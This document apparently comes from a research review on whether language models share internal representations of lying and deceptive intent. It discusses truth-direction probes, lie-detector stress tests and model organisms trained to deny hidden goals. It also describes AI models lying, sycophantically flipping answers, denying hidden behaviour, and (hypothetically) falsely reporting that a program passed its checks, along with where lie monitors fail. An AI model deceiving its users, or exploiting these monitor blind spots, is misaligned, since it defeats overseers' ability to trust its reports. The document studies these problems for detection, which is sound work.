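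### Why intent is hardest to label

Smith and colleagues compare deception in models with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, perhaps because whining has worked before, not because it has any idea what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. To tell the dog's kind of deception from the poker player's, an observer has to change the audience's beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

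The same test is difficult with a language model. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and in a conversation its only actions are its words.

Smith and colleagues also show how existing labels can go wrong:

- MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to contradict facts they know, includes a prompt in which the model plays a secret agent reporting to the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and face, as if writing fiction.
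- In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which is not how one deceives someone.
- When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They think the prompt changed its belief, in which case the claim wasn't a lie.

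These problems are worse in comparisons between models. The same prompt could produce a lie in one model, role-play in another and a changed belief in a third, so a probe may fail to transfer because the models are behaving differently.

### Truth directions

The simplest candidate for a shared feature is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for one in the LLaMA-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." True and false statements separated clearly along the main directions of variation in the models' hidden states.

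A direction that works on such statements might only track likely text. For the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability assigned by the 70-billion-parameter model. When Marks and Tegmark added "not" to each statement, the correlation became −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Negated statements therefore help separate truth from likelihood. The lie probes that followed, including one based on 2024 work by Bürger and colleagues, used both affirmative and negated statements.

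Model size also mattered. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about which number is larger grouped by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The direction was the same for both only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Two small models could therefore share surface features while lacking an abstract feature for truth, so results from comparing small models may not apply to large ones.

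Later work found that truth directions are less general than the early results suggested. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concluded that simple probes can find a truth direction when a model represents one distinctly, which some models may not do. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction depends on the layer, the type of task and the instructions. The direction emerged in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

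Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far probes generalise within Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. But they failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

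A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them, so this model has a general truth direction, even though probes trained on one dataset often miss it. However, steering along general directions slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. The model may encode general truth without using it to choose its answers.

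Ying and colleagues also found that chat training changes how a model represents sycophantic lies. Probes for other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the chat version. Smaller Llama models and Qwen models showed a similar drop. Since developers train their chat models differently, two base models may share more of this structure than the chat models built from them.

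### What lie probes detect

A probe trained on lies may detect whether the model is following instructions rather than whether it is lying. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a correct answer from the default assistant and a false one from the persona. In the original data, the two answers follow different system prompts, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona prompt.

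In a separate test, every correct answer broke a formatting instruction and every wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two candidate answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows the AUROC of five probes in Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
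|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near 0 in the last column means the probe almost always rated the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test. The researchers built the training data for their own probe, shown in the bottom row, to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score is unsurprising and its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence.

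The failures recurred in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Separately trained models may therefore mix truth with obedience in similar ways, and a probe for obedience could transfer between model families and be mistaken for a shared feature for lying. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two others like it, but scored 0.171 on the personas when both answers followed the same prompt.

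#### When a failed probe doesn't mean a missing feature

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the model doesn't represent the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on allies could be tracking either the true value or the prescribed answer, because the two are always the same with an ally. If it tracks the prescribed answer, it will rank the true values backwards when tested on rivals.

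In a Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived rivals, a probe trained on examples with allies scored 0.006 on rivals at the final layer. A probe trained on both scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have decoded a copy of the secret value retained from the prompt, but its score shows that the hidden states still contained that value. If a truth probe scores below chance in a second model, it may have learned the wrong label in the first.

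#### Lies that models learned in training

The probes in the table were trained mostly on lies that models were prompted to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also tested seven existing families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. They found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. One model, trained to hide a belief that the user is female, assumed the user was male in 23% of new tasks in which gender mattered.

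They then trained 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each organism reasoned about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought (the working it writes before answering) but denied the behaviour when asked. One used feminine endings when translating a user's words into French, then claimed not to know the user's gender.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. For a standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, about chance. For a "Did you lie?" probe, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both, so part of the drop in accuracy came from badly placed thresholds. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the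 chain of thought revealed the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on a set of organisms that included seven from Cooney and colleagues. They trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens, on about 163,000 transcripts labelled from the conversation alone. On five of eight organisms, these probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997.

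They also ran an unusually strict control for wording. Two organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995, which a classifier that reads only the words could not do.

The probe may still have detected little more than researchers could learn by asking the model. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. They trained a separate probe for each organism, and all the organisms came from one Qwen model, so the experiment doesn't test universality.

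Another of their organisms promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal. At a threshold with about 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's persona for free users may in some sense believe the denial. By contrast, von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther persona's claims as lies because they contradict what the default assistant believes. Whether a feature correctly detects lies could therefore depend on which definition a study uses.

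*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another, even within a single model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors for Qwen models that were trained on one dataset and tested on another flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when set to catch 90% of lies. Transfer between models should therefore be compared with transfer between kinds of lie within a single model.

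### Do misalignment and persona directions converge?

Deception could also be part of a broader feature for bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), earlier work found that independently fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction for this behaviour. The paper argues that the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning and encode a kind of character.

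If so, convergence between fine-tuned copies of one model is weak evidence for universality, because every copy inherits the same directions. This limits the evidence from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Attention heads move information between tokens, and three of the five that contributed most to misalignment were the same in every version. Activity from these heads in one version could partly replace their activity in another.

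*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) comes closer to a test across models. In each of four models, misalignment training amplified SAE features for the same themes: requests to bypass restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. This is consistent with shared persona features, but the study compared the features' themes without matching individual features across models, so two features described as "manipulation" could be active on quite different texts.

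Language models differ substantially in their behaviour. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) used the effects of personas on other models to predict their effects on a target model's answers. These predictions typically explained 47% of the variation on new questions, while the target's own base version explained 62% to 79%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. A direction for "misalignment" might therefore represent a different mixture of behaviours in each model.

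### Rift: moving a deception probe between families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) is the most direct test of a shared deception feature. It trained a probe on one model's lies and applied it to models from other families. The three models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each gave honest answers and lies about 24 facts in geography, science and history. For the lies, the prompt set up a fictional game in which the model had to stay in character and give a wrong answer.

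Nyoma used relative representations, the same kind of method that Bakker and Louizos used for other probes. All three models read the same 48 neutral texts, called anchors. The hidden state h of a reply then becomes a list of its cosine similarities to the hidden states a₁ to a₄₈ of the anchors:

r(h) = [cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈)], where cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖ · ‖a‖)

Suppose there are only two anchors, at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A, and a reply at (3, 4). The reply's list of similarities is (0.6, 0.8). Model B has the same arrangement, rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise and doubled in size, so the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the reply is at (−8, 6). All the coordinates are different, but the list is still (0.6, 0.8). The method also works for hidden states of different widths, because every list has 48 entries. However, it loses any information that the similarities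 to the anchors don't reflect.

Nyoma standardised the lists within each model and trained a logistic probe on one model at a time. Across the six pairs of different models, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. With 24 lies and 24 honest answers, a single score near 0.93 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, but chance can't explain all six scores.

The probes were also tested on a different kind of lie, from a bluffing game in which the model was prompted to make the user believe something false. The mean AUROC was 0.873 when only the format of the lie changed and 0.821 when the model family changed too, so the probes kept about 86% of their above-chance performance across families. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many of the 18 transfers between formats were statistically significant, reporting 16 in one place and all but one in another.

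A probe trained on English lies also detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0, so it doesn't depend on English words. The test covered only capital cities and used a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it provides no evidence about agreement between models. The result may not extend to other traits either. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that models represent their default persona differently across languages, although it cites earlier work in which refusal directions were roughly parallel across 14 languages.

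#### What the probe may have learned

The main weakness is that honest answers followed a short, direct question, while role-play lies followed instructions for a game. The bluffing prompt has different wording, but it also describes a game and asks for something false. A feature for "the user wants a false answer" could therefore pass both tests, and so might a feature for words such as "game", "wrong" and "false". Nyoma reports no word-count baseline. A better control would use the role-play prompt for both honest answers and lies, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

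Prompt length is another problem. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to match the length of the lie prompts, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer fell sharply or reversed in the pairs that included Phi-3, with the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 dropping from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler caused unusually large changes in Phi-3's hidden states, so the cause could be either prompt length or the filler itself. The length-controlled evidence therefore covers only one pair of model families. The language result held under the same control.

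Nyoma tried to make Qwen2.5-1.5B lie by adding the deception direction as it answered eight questions that it normally got right. All eight answers became false by a loose standard, but they were incoherent, and none was a plausible lie. One answer, for example, was "Snowfall" instead of Everest. Subtracting the direction when the model was lying never restored the truth. These failures don't rule out a deception feature, since good probe directions often steer badly, but they mean that steering provides no evidence here that the probe detects more than the prompt.

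*Rift* also tries to separate lying from simply being wrong. Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. The test measures how much of the variation in the hidden states lies outside their eight strongest directions:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ values are the sizes of the variation along each direction, from largest to smallest. The figure was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher for the triggered model, which Nyoma attributes to a conflict with what the model knows. A control for wrongness is a good idea, but the triggered prompts also contain an extra word, and this measure rises with the length of the text.

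### Evidence on intent

There is little evidence on whether language models share features for intent. None of these studies clearly separates intent from instructions and then tests whether a probe for intent transfers between separately trained models. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out and detect only statements that the model believes to be false.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) claim in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes capture intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, using true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the model had not yet reached the part that makes it true or false. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected other kinds of deception, while the choice of statements explained 2.5%.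 In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

These figures show that the content of the facts matters little, but they are equally consistent with a probe that detects instructions and one that detects intent. The two classes differ only in the instruction, so the probe can't learn to distinguish what a model intends from what the prompt asks for. A probe of the same type scored 0.438 when von Klinski and colleagues gave both classes the same persona prompt.

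Natarajan and colleagues also found that different kinds of deception need different probes. A standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Choosing the best from a set of probes for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, raised the mean to 0.797, though the researchers chose after seeing the results. If deception has no single representation within one model, researchers need to test separately whether two models share a representation of each kind.

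The bluffing game in *Rift* comes somewhat closer to testing intent, because the model has a goal and invents its own falsehood. Qwen2.5-7B chose to lie about 24 of the 35 facts Nyoma tried. But the goal came from the prompt, and the honest answers used for comparison came from a different prompt about helping a teammate.

A direct test would change what the audience knows, as in the example of the dog. Suppose a model falsely reports that a program passed its checks. Researchers could repeat the task but tell the model that the user has already seen the checks fail. The model should keep reporting success if it does so out of habit, but it has no reason to if its aim was to mislead the user. A feature for intent should be active in the original task only in models that stop making the false report in the repeated one. Researchers could then look for the same feature in another model family.

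A language model could deceive people systematically without having a feature for deceptive intent. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can regularly use a particular kind of attack without an internal feature for it, because it chooses every move by the same general search. If two models deceived people in this way, a test would find no shared feature for deceptive intent.

### A worked test of a claimed shared feature

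Suppose a researcher finds two SAE features in model A, called X and Y, that are both active on lies. Each has a partner in models B and C, which come from other developers and use different tokenizers and training data. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. The researcher scores each reply by a feature's average activity on it, and tests both features as follows:

1. Choose 200 other features in A that are active about as often as X and Y, and pair them with features in B in the same way. The match for X or Y should be better than for nearly all of these.
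2. Train a word-count classifier on the role-play lies that first drew attention to X and Y. It shows how far words alone can go.
3. Test the features on unseen lie formats, such as lies under pressure and denials of a hidden goal. Honest and false replies should follow the same prompts and use similar words.
4. Compare lies that never mention deception with honest text about lying, such as accurate reports of fraud trials.
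5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the partners in B and C.
6. Steer B along the partner's direction and count plausible false answers to questions that B normally gets right. Compare this with a random direction and a direction built only from output words, both with the same side effects.

| Hypothetical result | X | Y | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with partner in B | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.40 (exceeded by 5% of frequency-matched features) |
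| Role-play lies in A, AUROC | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 (word counts) |
| Unseen lie formats in A, AUROC | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.58 (word counts) |
| Lies against honest text about lying in A, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.18 (word counts) |
| Unseen lie formats in B and C, AUROC | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.58 (word counts) |
| Lies against honest text about lying in B and C, AUROC | 0.80, 0.76 | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.18 (word counts) |
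| Plausible lies when steering B | 22% | 4% | 3% (random), 5% (output words) |

Y is a shared feature, but it represents talk about lying rather than lying itself. It has the stronger match between models, scores higher on familiar lies, and easily beats the frequency-matched features. On the later tests, however, its scores stay close to those of the word counts. Its AUROC of 0.21 means that an honest report about lying activates Y more than an actual lie does 79% of the time.

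The results support the claim that X is abstract. It still works when the format changes, it doesn't flag honest reports as lies, and its partners keep 86% and 78% of its above-chance performance on unseen formats. Steering also produces far more lies than either control. If steering had failed, the detection results would still be evidence of a shared feature, but the researcher couldn't claim that B uses it when lying. If X had passed in A but its partners had scored 0.55, A might have an abstract feature that B and C lack, or the pairing method might have picked the wrong partners.

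Even X would make a poor monitor without further work. If the scores for lies and honest replies in B follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 means catching about 14% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies.

The results for X also don't show that it represents an intent to deceive. Suppose the researcher adds replies that are true but misleading, such as a report that lists only the checks a program passed. If X separates these from straightforward replies with an AUROC of only 0.54, and is just as active when the model knows that the user can't be fooled, then X would be a shared feature for stating something the model believes to be false. A monitor built on X would miss the misleading report.
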